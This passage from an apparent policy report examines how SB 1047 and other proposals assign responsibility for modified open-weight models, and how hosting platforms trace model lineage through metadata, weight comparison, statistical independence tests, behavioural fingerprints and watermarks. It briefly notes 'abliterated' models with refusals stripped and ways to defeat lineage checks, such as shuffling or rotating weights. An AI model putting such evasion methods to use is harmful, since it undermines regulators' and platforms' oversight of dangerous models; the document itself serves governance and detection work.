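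Later that month a fixed figure of 3×10²⁵ operations replaced the ratio. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), doubts that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. It cites leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one fine-tuning token for every 65 million tokens in the original training. The comparison shows how much a model could change with less than 3×10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, though a change in behaviour is not necessarily a dangerous new ability.

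The committee's amendments also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and the clause on modifications by outside experts. The final bill substituted a weaker requirement that the developer's safety protocol describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications. Another change closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to different machines and claim the copy as an exempt derivative.

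The last amendments, in August, added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million. Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a modifier would take on duties only if it did all 3×10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning itself. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from coordinating smaller runs to evade the rule. Those principles would not cover strangers who each happened to train the previous person's upload.

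| Version (2024) | What the modifier had to add to become responsible | For a base of 10²⁶ | For a base of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | No amount was enough | – | – |
| Early June | More than 25% of the base's compute | 2.5×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| Later in June | 3×10²⁵ operations | 3×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ |
| August | 3×10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million | 3×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ |

The change from a ratio to a fixed figure made little difference for the smallest covered models, but for a base model ten times larger it would have made the modifier responsible after adding 3 per cent.

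### What counted as a derivative in the final bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model derivative" as any of four things:

- "An unmodified copy of a covered model";
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25 integer or floating point operations", at a cost above $10 million;
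- a copy "combined with other software".

Under the bill, the original developer had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The developer could not release the model openly if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or anything other people made from it, would cause or materially enable such harm.

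A merged model would probably have counted as a copy combined with other software, since another clause of the bill treats other models as software. An adapter would probably have counted too. A distilled student model would not have counted, because it contains no copy of its teacher. However, the developer's protocol still had to address whether the developer's model could help someone create another dangerous one.

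The third item in the definition seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a version that someone had stripped of its safeguards for $50 would not have counted as a derivative. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz instead takes the original developer to be responsible for every fine-tune that costs less than $10 million. A court would probably have agreed with him, because the bill provided for a liberal reading that served its purposes.

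Falling compute prices would have opened another gap. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $20 million instead of $100 million. Fine-tuning with 4×10²⁵ operations would then cost $8 million. That is too little to make the modifier responsible, but the fine-tuning would use too much compute for the result to be a derivative. Mowshowitz expected 3×10²⁵ operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027.

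### Base models just below the threshold

The bill defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and another company trains it further with 8×10²⁵. The resulting model has taken 1.7×10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold, but each company's own run was too small to count as training a covered model. The second company's work was not fine-tuning under the bill either, because the model it started from was not covered.

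The state might have argued that the finished model was "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever carried them out. It would still have had nobody to hold responsible, because the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a model with enough compute of their own or did enough fine-tuning of an existing covered model, and neither company had done either.

Under SB 1047, Meta would have had no duties for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train and was published while the legislature was debating the bill, or for anything people made from it. A company could also have almost quadrupled the model's training compute without acquiring any duties. SB 53, which Wiener carried through the legislature a year later, counts compute cumulatively, as SB 1047 did not, but it does not make the original developer responsible for derivatives made by strangers.

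### The case for holding the original developer responsible

Supporters could point out that the bill applied to very few companies, all of them rich. A developer had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model. Mowshowitz dismissed the idea that anyone spending $100 million was a small business that couldn't afford to comply. Companies of that size are also easy to find, unlike many of the people who modify their models.

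The original developer also decides whether to release the weights, and nobody can reverse a release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), who supported the bill, wrote that he had always favoured open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this use, but they gave little protection once the weights were public.

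Mowshowitz also argued that if the modifier used less than a quarter of the original compute, the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences. He added that ending the developer's responsibility after any change at all would amount to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that anyone could easily remove. The first argument is weaker, because someone who fine-tunes a model to design pathogens may do very little of the training but contribute almost all of what makes the model dangerous.

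### The case against

Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the person who misused the model. She wrote that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use. The researcher Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that her account didn't match his understanding of the bill. Few budding coders spend $100 million on a training run, but large companies can't predict every use of their models either.

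Industry groups made the same objection. In a May letter published by the trade association SIIA (2024), a coalition complained that the bill ignored the other companies involved in building and using AI, and could make developers liable for uses they did not control. In the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce argues that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's opponents, including Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, said developers feared liability for models their customers had modified. In June Meta's Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

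Other critics worried more about the effect on everyone who uses open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, predicted in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that this would hurt start-ups in particular, because many can't afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but thought that, as written, it would harm the open-source community. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, expected fewer new models from anyone but the largest companies, because the bill gave special treatment to people who built on those companies' models.

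Some of these objections were weaker against the final text. A developer had to shut down only the copies it controlled, so it did not need to build a remote "kill switch" into published weights. The standard was reasonable care rather than strict liability, and the state could seek penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation ($10 million for a $100 million model) and 30 per cent for later ones, in addition to damages. Calvin adds that if the modifier could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have "materially enabled" the harm. This defence would rarely succeed if the base model cost $100 million to train.

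Under the final bill, the original developer stopped being responsible for a modified model only after fine-tuning on a very large scale. Wiener therefore went too far in the other direction when he said, in MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), that developers would not be responsible if someone tweaked an open model and effectively turned it into a different one. Below that scale, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what people might do with the model, and nobody had settled what that required. Sherman also complained that the standards developers would have to meet didn't exist. He was right about tests of modified models, for which Casper and colleagues could still find no standard procedure in 2026.

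### How far below the limit a developer would have to stay

A release ban with a fixed compute limit would make this duty much heavier. Suppose the law forbids releasing any model above a limit L and punishes the original developer if someone publishes a derivative above it. If the largest derivative has k times the base model's compute, the developer is safe only if its own training compute C satisfies:

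C ≤ L/k

The value of k depends on how much other people can add before they become responsible. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Largest derivative the original developer answers for | k | Largest safe base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base plus 25%, as in the early June version of SB 1047 | 1.25 | 8×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Base plus one third, as in the EU guidelines | 1.33 | 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Four times the base | 4 | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP |

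A factor of four is realistic, since Cursor's Composer 2 has roughly four times the compute of its base model. Moonshot's base model, at an estimated 5.9×10²⁴ FLOP, would have been lawful under the limit but more than twice the size Moonshot could safely have published.

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a quarter of the compute will achieve in about nine months what the full amount achieves today. Open models from cautious developers who stayed below a quarter of the limit would therefore be about nine months behind the most capable models the law allowed, in addition to any lag caused by the limit itself.

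Even a developer who trains a base model with a quarter of the threshold compute is safe only if nobody adds more than three times the original amount. Without a cut-off on the developer's liability, no base model is small enough to be safe, because a rich company could take a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and add 10²⁵. This would be a poor use of money, but the developer's lawyers could not rule it out. Strict liability for every derivative would therefore come close to a ban on open release at any size, as Lofgren feared.

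A 25 per cent cut-off has the same weakness as the EU's one-third rule. Seven people in a chain could each add just under 25 per cent and together multiply the compute by more than four. To protect the original developer, the cut-off would have to apply to the total compute that everyone has added since the original release.

### A duty that ends at release

A lighter rule would require the original developer only to take reasonable steps before publishing the model. The developer would test which capabilities a specified amount of further training could bring out, and publish the results with the model's cumulative compute. A developer that did this honestly would not be liable if someone later took the model over the threshold.

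Under this rule, a developer could publish a model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP. If a company added 2×10²⁴ FLOP and released the result, the company, not the original developer, would be breaking the law, and it would have the figures to know that. The original developer would not have to stay further below the threshold in case others added compute. The drawback is that when an anonymous person publishes a forbidden derivative, there may be nobody liable whom the authorities can reach. But punishing the original developer wouldn't remove the file either, and under a compute limit the developer could have prevented the derivative only by publishing a smaller model or none.

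A margin makes more sense under a capability threshold, because the developer can measure part of it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, by training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as it could. If such a test takes a model over the threshold, the developer knows that other people could do the same once the model is published, and it is fair to hold the developer responsible for publishing it anyway. If a careful test doesn't take the model over the threshold, the developer has done all that anyone could reasonably ask. The final version of SB 1047 was closer to this duty than to strict liability, but it left developers, auditors and courts to work out how extensive the test should be.

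### Small firms under Anthropic's framework

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments to SB 1047. They followed a letter in which the company offered its support if legislators changed the bill. *Advanced AI Framework*, the proposal for US law that Anthropic (2026) published in June, has no rule on derivatives.

The framework applies to developers that develop models needing more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It doesn't specify whether the FLOP figure includes the training of someone else's base model.

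The answer makes no difference for a small firm. Suppose company B in the three-party case earns $30 million a year. Its derivative has taken 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP in total, but B is exempt because of its size. If company A is small too, neither has any duties. The exemption also extends well beyond firms that most people would call small. At $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, a company with little revenue could spend a $900 million research budget on a single training run of 9×10²⁶ FLOP, 90 times the compute threshold, and publish the weights without testing them.

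If the base model comes from a large developer and was itself trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, that developer must assess its risks in four areas, including biological weapons and hacking, and publish the results. It must also engage an independent evaluator. But the framework doesn't require anyone to test what the model could do after further training. One possible ground for government action is a finding that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even after accounting for active safeguards. An evaluator of an open model would have to decide how much credit to give safeguards that any user can remove. In extreme cases the government could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

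The financial exemption is reasonable for transparency rules, which cost money and are mainly useful for frontier companies. It would not work for a release threshold, because a published file is equally available to the public whatever its publisher earns. A drafter who borrowed Anthropic's criteria would need to drop the financial condition for anyone who publishes weights, or rely entirely on testing the base models.

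### What licence terms can do

An original developer's one other way to influence derivatives is the licence it publishes with the weights. An early version of SB 1047 relied on this by requiring developers who could not rule out hazardous capabilities to place "reasonable requirements" on people who made derivatives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). For an open model, a licence is the only practical place to put these requirements.

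A licence can forbid particular uses and require modifiers to pass the same terms on to their own users. The developer can sue an identifiable company that breaks the terms. This deters businesses to some extent, because their customers and investors don't want a lawsuit, but it doesn't deter anonymous uploaders. Someone who gets the weights from a repost may never have agreed to the terms, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, so the developer may have no claim against that person.

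A licence also cannot transfer a duty that the law has given to the developer. The final SB 1047 voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in return for access to a developer's products. Without that clause, every open model would probably have come with a term making its users responsible for everything. Developers would have relied on that term in court, and most users would have been unable to pay. For the same reason, a regulator enforcing a release ban should give a developer little credit for a licence term that merely forbids derivatives above the limit, which the ban already does.

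Licence terms could also affect what a developer has to report. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to report any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. If an open licence allows all modifications, arguably none is unauthorised, even one that turns the model into a tool for attacking hospitals. A developer whose licence forbids malicious changes would therefore have more to report than one whose licence permits everything, which gives developers a reason not to forbid them. The definition of a reportable modification should depend on the harm the modification could do.

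Licences are better suited to collecting information. A developer could require anyone who publishes a derivative to name the base model, state how much compute they added, and impose the same condition on anyone who builds on their model. This would take an honest publisher a few minutes and give later publishers the figures they need to calculate the cumulative compute. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin would leave the information out.

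## Hosting platforms and the tracing of lineage

A hosting platform can remove a derivative even if its publisher is anonymous or abroad, but it usually knows only what the publisher chose to write about the model.

### What a model hub does

Hugging Face is the main hub for open models. A publisher creates a repository there, which holds the weights, configuration files and a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, training and limits. The card can contain structured metadata, including a field called "base_model" in which the publisher names the model they started from. Hugging Face uses these entries to link models to their derivatives.

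Publishers can gate a model, requiring people to log in and accept conditions before downloading it. They can also approve each request by hand. Gating gives the publisher a list of names, but anyone on the list can repost the files. The platform can also restrict or remove a repository that breaks its rules.

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, the number of model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by about 2,500 a day. In September, software run by AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

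Counts of derivatives vary by source. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, consistent with that rate. Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). It may have included models on other sites or models that don't declare a base. Such totals may omit distilled students entirely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for example, counts a model as derived only if it is built from another model's weights.

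Few of these models are widely used. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Some derivatives without safeguards are among the popular models. Of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four were described in their names as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that a model's refusals have been removed by editing its weights. Two of the four showed more than 1.7 million downloads each.

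### Missing and wrong declarations

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the "base_model" field is optional and that nobody verifies it. It cites an earlier study which found that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face document no parent. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories in March 2026 and found that 74.2 per cent had no lineage metadata. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3 per cent had none. These figures somewhat overstate the number of missing declarations, because some of the models were trained from scratch and have no parent.

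Metadata fields that are filled in can also be wrong. *TensorDex* describes users who copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that obscure the true lineage. Merges complicate lineage further, because a model with several parents doesn't fit a simple family tree. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that methods that reconstruct lineage from metadata become unreliable when people merge models.

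The text of a model card sometimes names the base model when the metadata does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested 2,055 derivatives after removing their metadata. A simple program that listed the model names in each card found the right base for 54.3 per cent of them. The program would probably do worse on the whole hub, since the test could use only models whose base was already known.

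In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40 per cent of publishers and 45 per cent of people who reuse models named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups rely on metadata and reputation to check a base model and seldom inspect its files.

Information about compute is scarcer still. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models. Training datasets were named for about 39 per cent of them and training settings were given for 25 per cent, but energy use was reported for only 19 models. A platform would usually have nothing to check a declared FLOP total against.

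### What EU law asks of a host

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. The first upload to a public hub places the model on the EU market, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before then. The host takes on none of these duties by storing the file. The Act places duties on distributors of AI systems but has no equivalent category for models. The Commission can demand that a provider withdraw a model, but this power is of little use if nobody can find the provider.

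The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, fills part of this gap. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it does. It must give people an easy way to report such content and must tell uploaders why it removed their files. Online platforms above a minimum size must also handle complaints about removals and suspend users who frequently upload plainly illegal content. Heavier duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it grew to 13 million users in 2025, so it is probably below that line, although the Act also counts visitors without an account.

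The Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, directly or through a related activity. Weights published in breach of a release ban would therefore count as illegal content, even if the ban did not mention hosts.

A notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that a model contains someone's stolen medical records might meet that standard, but a complaint that a model took 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train would not, because the host cannot confirm that figure from the model file. A regulator that wanted quick removals would have to conduct its own investigation of the model and send the platform its decision.

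The Digital Services Act also forbids governments from imposing on platforms a general duty to monitor what users store. In 2019, under an older law with the same prohibition, the EU's Court of Justice allowed an order requiring Facebook to remove content identical or equivalent to a post already found illegal. By analogy, a court could probably order a platform to block copies of a particular forbidden model. A duty to search every upload for unknown forbidden models would be much harder to defend without new legislation.

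*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, examines how these problems are handled by Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, where people mostly share image models. They argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because a model can contain illegal material and can also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model to see what it produces, and even then sees only the outputs for the prompts they tried.

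One of Gorwa and Veale's cases is GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber made in 2022 by fine-tuning an open model on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads, after a public argument during which its staff were still working out their policy. Gorwa and Veale found platforms relying on licences, access restrictions, automated moderation and public discussion of new rules. They consider all of these useful but limited. They would like regulators to be able to intervene through platforms fairly and proportionately, which would require more staff and expertise than moderating in response to complaints.

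### The UK offence for image generators

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, is a precedent for criminal rules on model files. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A generator is anything, including electronic information, made or adapted to create such images or help create them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for creating these images, so most of the files concerned are derivatives.

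The offence covers the person who fine-tunes the model, the person who uploads it and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy. It also covers an adapter stored apart from its base model, because a file only has to help create illegal images. It doesn't cover the developer of a general image model, even if the model could produce such images, because they didn't make it for that purpose.

Under the usual protection for hosts, a platform commits no offence by storing a generator it doesn't know about, if it removes the file promptly after finding out. This works fairly well because the purpose of such a file often shows in its name, its description or the examples beside it. A moderator would find no such clues that a model exceeds a compute threshold, and few that it exceeds a capability threshold.

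The bill also shows that a ban can obstruct testing, because someone who checks whether a model can generate these images may commit a crime by generating them. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let authorised developers and child-protection groups run such tests. A release ban that also covered possession or transfer would need a similar exception for laboratories.

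### Three possible duties and their cost

A law could require platforms to remove models on notice, to check what publishers declare about lineage and compute, or to test models before publishing them. The costs below assume 2,500 new models a day.

| Duty | Work for each upload | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Removal on notice | None until a notice arrives | Depends on the number of notices |
| Checking lineage | About 2 minutes of computer time | 83 machine-hours a day |
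| Testing at $100 a model | One cheap automated test | $91 million a year |
| Testing at $1 million a model | One thorough test | $2.5 billion a day |

Removal on notice costs the least and fits existing law. Its weakness is that a popular model may be downloaded thousands of times before anyone complains. The duty would work better if the regulator sent platforms a fingerprint of each forbidden model, so they could recognise later uploads of the same weights.

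Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, checks the lineage of a model with 7 billion parameters in about two minutes on an ordinary computer, reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. At that rate, four machines running around the clock could keep up with daily uploads, and 100 machines could check the existing 3.2 million models in about six weeks. Real costs would be higher, since many models are larger or in formats the tool can't read, but a platform could easily afford them.

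The platform could also make the "base_model" field compulsory, with "none" as a permitted answer. An honest publisher could fill it in within a few seconds, and a false answer would become evidence of intent. Comparing the weights would expose some false answers.

A model's lineage gives only a minimum for its cumulative compute, because a derivative's total can't be lower than its base model's. It doesn't show how much compute the publisher added. If the base is already above the limit, showing that a model descends from it is enough to establish that the model is above the limit too. If the base took 9×10²⁴ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁵, the platform still has to rely on the publisher's figure for the added compute.

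A platform could at least exclude most small models from the check on compute. By the standard formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after training on 83 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The cut-off should use the total number of parameters in the file, because a limit of 50 billion active parameters would have exempted Composer 2, whose base uses only 32 billion for each token. A few small models could still exceed the threshold through merging or very heavy reinforcement learning. Excluding models by size also wouldn't work for a capability threshold.

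Testing before publication is the only duty that could catch an unknown danger in time. But it would turn the platform into a licensing authority, and it is far too expensive to do for every upload. Even a cheap automated test would require someone to fix many of the models first. In *Bolo* (2026), many popular Hugging Face models failed to run with the platform's standard code, often because supporting software was missing.

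Limiting tests to the most popular 1.5 per cent would reduce the number to about 38 a day, but nobody knows which models will be popular until people have downloaded them. It would work better to exempt lightly trained derivatives of tested models and have publishers pay for the remaining tests.

If platforms have a duty to check other people's models, it also matters who owns the platform. In August 2026, 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* reported that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia publishes its own open models and sells chips to most of the companies that publish others. A platform with such an owner shouldn't have the final say on whether a competitor's model is lawful.

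### Mirrors and peer-to-peer copies

A hub in a country without the rule can keep offering a forbidden model, as can a university server or a file-sharing service. Peer-to-peer networks need no host, because each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others. The file stays available as long as a few of them remain connected. Meta's leaked LLaMA weights spread this way, and copies of GPT-4chan remained available after Hugging Face blocked it.

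Platforms can block exact copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and comparing it with a list of hashes of banned models. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone can get past this check. Comparing the weights themselves is more robust, because a copy with small edits still has nearly the same weights as the original.

Removing a model from the main hub still deters casual users, because downloads are concentrated on a few repositories. Large models are also awkward to share outside the hub, since one with a trillion parameters can take up a terabyte or more of storage.

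### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little, so a derivative still resembles its base. The simplest measure is cosine similarity. If a and b are lists of corresponding weights from two models, it is:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed version of the model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

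Their tool samples about half a million weights from each type of matrix, always at the same positions, so that it can compare the same weights across models. It also compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, the small vectors that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of some matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A statistical model combines the four measures into a probability, and the tool reports a match only if that probability is at least 0.90.

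In a test on real models with documented parents, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives. It made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.943 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.660.

The tool can also work out what went into a merge. Most merges are close to weighted sums of their parents, so the sampled weights are too:

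y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Here y, x₀ and xᵢ are the samples from the merged model, the shared base and parent i. The tool finds the shares βᵢ that fit best. For one merge of three models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the case ambiguous because two of the parents were almost indistinguishable. A regulator could use such estimates to list the training runs behind a merge, but only if the parents were among the candidates it tried.

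This method requires both sets of weights, which is no obstacle for an open release. Several kinds of change defeat it. The tool found no match for a model whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. Someone can also reorder or rotate the weights without changing how the model works, which defeats three of the four measures because the positions no longer correspond, but doesn't affect the singular values. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool can withstand an opponent willing to retrain the model.

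It is also unclear from these results whether the tool would recognise a very heavily trained derivative such as Composer 2, which added three times the compute used to train its base. The test included two code models made by continued pre-training, but each was trained on additional data amounting to less than a third of its base's training data.

A similarity score also means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. People argued for days about what 0.927 meant, until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The higher score makes a common origin more likely, but no neutral party could repeat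 the analysis.

### Testing for independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). If two models started from separate random weights, units in the same position have no special relationship, so shuffling the first model's units should not make it less similar to the second.

The test shuffles the units many times and counts how often a shuffled version is at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled one was:

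p = (1 + m) / (1 + N)

N is the number of shuffles, and m is the number of them that match the original similarity. If m is 0 after 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. Independent models would give a result that low at most once in 1,000 tests, so the tester can choose the rate of false positives in advance. Among 210 pairs of open models, the researchers correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, including some with a great deal of later training.

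The guarantee holds only if the models have the same structure, and a publisher can defeat the test by shuffling the units before release. A second version matches up units that behave alike before comparing the models, and it can handle shuffling, changes of structure and retrained individual layers. It has no exact guarantee, though it worked reliably in the experiments. Both versions require the weights of both models.

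### Fingerprints in behaviour

If a company offers a model only as a service, outsiders have to trace its lineage from the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena describe one method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). It sends the same prompts to two models and checks whether their continuations match more often than those of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives.

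These error rates are too high for automatic enforcement, but the method requires no cooperation. It becomes less reliable as further training changes a model's answers, and a service can disguise its model by adding hidden instructions or rewriting the output. Models from different companies can also give similar answers because they learned from the same public text.

Researchers who have both sets of weights can compare the models' internal activity as they process the same text. Bin Adil and Aamir consider one such method, REEF, the most robust published, although it requires running both models on specialised chips. A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a strange answer to a secret prompt. If the fingerprint survives later training, it makes identification easy, but this method can't help with models that are already public.

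### Detecting distillation

Comparing weights can't link a student to its teacher, so the most reliable evidence is a watermark, which the teacher's owner has to add to the teacher's text before the student is trained on it. The owner uses a secret key to make certain words slightly more likely, too subtly for readers to notice. A student trained on enough of this text also becomes more likely to use those words.

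In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected traces of a teacher model's watermark in a student model when only 5 per cent of the student's training text carried it. The probability of such a result by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. The test requires the watermark key and access to the student. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers, mixing in more text from other sources or training the student further weakens the signal. A match can't show whether the student's developer bought the answers or found them on a public website.

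Without a watermark, the evidence is much weaker. *Who Taught You That?* (2025), by Wadhwa and colleagues, found that shared wording is an unreliable guide to a student model's teacher, while typical sentence structures work better. The method picks from a list of possible teachers, so it can't establish that distillation happened. Some models give another company's name when asked what they are, but they could have learned that answer from the many chatbot transcripts on the web.

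### How Composer 2's base became known

None of these methods was needed to identify the base of Composer 2. Cursor launched the model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi. A user who looked at the software's connection settings reportedly saw a model identifier containing Kimi's name and posted it online. eWeek also credits users with the discovery, while The Decoder credits Kimi employees who had examined the model. Cursor then confirmed the base, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

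The licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, but this had not ensured disclosure. If Cursor had given the model a neutral internal name, outsiders could have judged its origin only from its behaviour, because the weights were private. If Cursor had published the weights, Moonshot could have compared them with its own. A regulator can't count on a company revealing a model's origin by mistake, but it can protect and reward people who report such a slip, including the company's own staff.

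### Wrong flags

A test that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform checks uploads for a hidden forbidden base model, and the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of models without one. Among 100,000 such models, it will flag 1,000. Hugging Face receives 100,000 new models about every 40 days.

Suppose another 100 uploads do hide a forbidden base, and the test finds 90 of them. The platform then has 1,090 flags, of which only 90, or about one in twelve, are right. If it deleted every flagged model, it would remove about eleven lawful models for each unlawful one.

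Bin Adil and Aamir's result of no false matches in 107 comparisons doesn't rule this out. A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent would make no mistakes in 107 comparisons about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 2.8 per cent would make none about one time in twenty. Bin Adil and Aamir say themselves that their perfect score means only that they saw no errors in a small sample.

False matches become more likely as the list of forbidden models grows. The database holds 37 base models. If each comparison had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false match, 31 per cent of uploads derived from none of these models would still match at least one.

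A platform could greatly reduce wrong flags by acting only on results from Zhu and colleagues' test that would occur by chance once in a million comparisons. Checking 100,000 uploads against 37 models would then produce about four wrong flags, if the test's assumptions held. However, the stricter standard would miss more of the heavily modified derivatives.

A match between two models shows only a shared origin. Both may descend from the same lawful ancestor without either being derived from the other. When a model is flagged, the platform should therefore ask the publisher for an explanation and have a person review the evidence before the model is removed. But it could immediately block near-exact copies of a model that the regulator has already banned.

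The publisher also needs a way to contest the finding. Bin Adil and Aamir have published their fingerprints and code so that anyone can repeat a comparison. A regulator could require the same of any tool that platforms use for enforcement, but publishing it would also let evaders test their models before uploading them.
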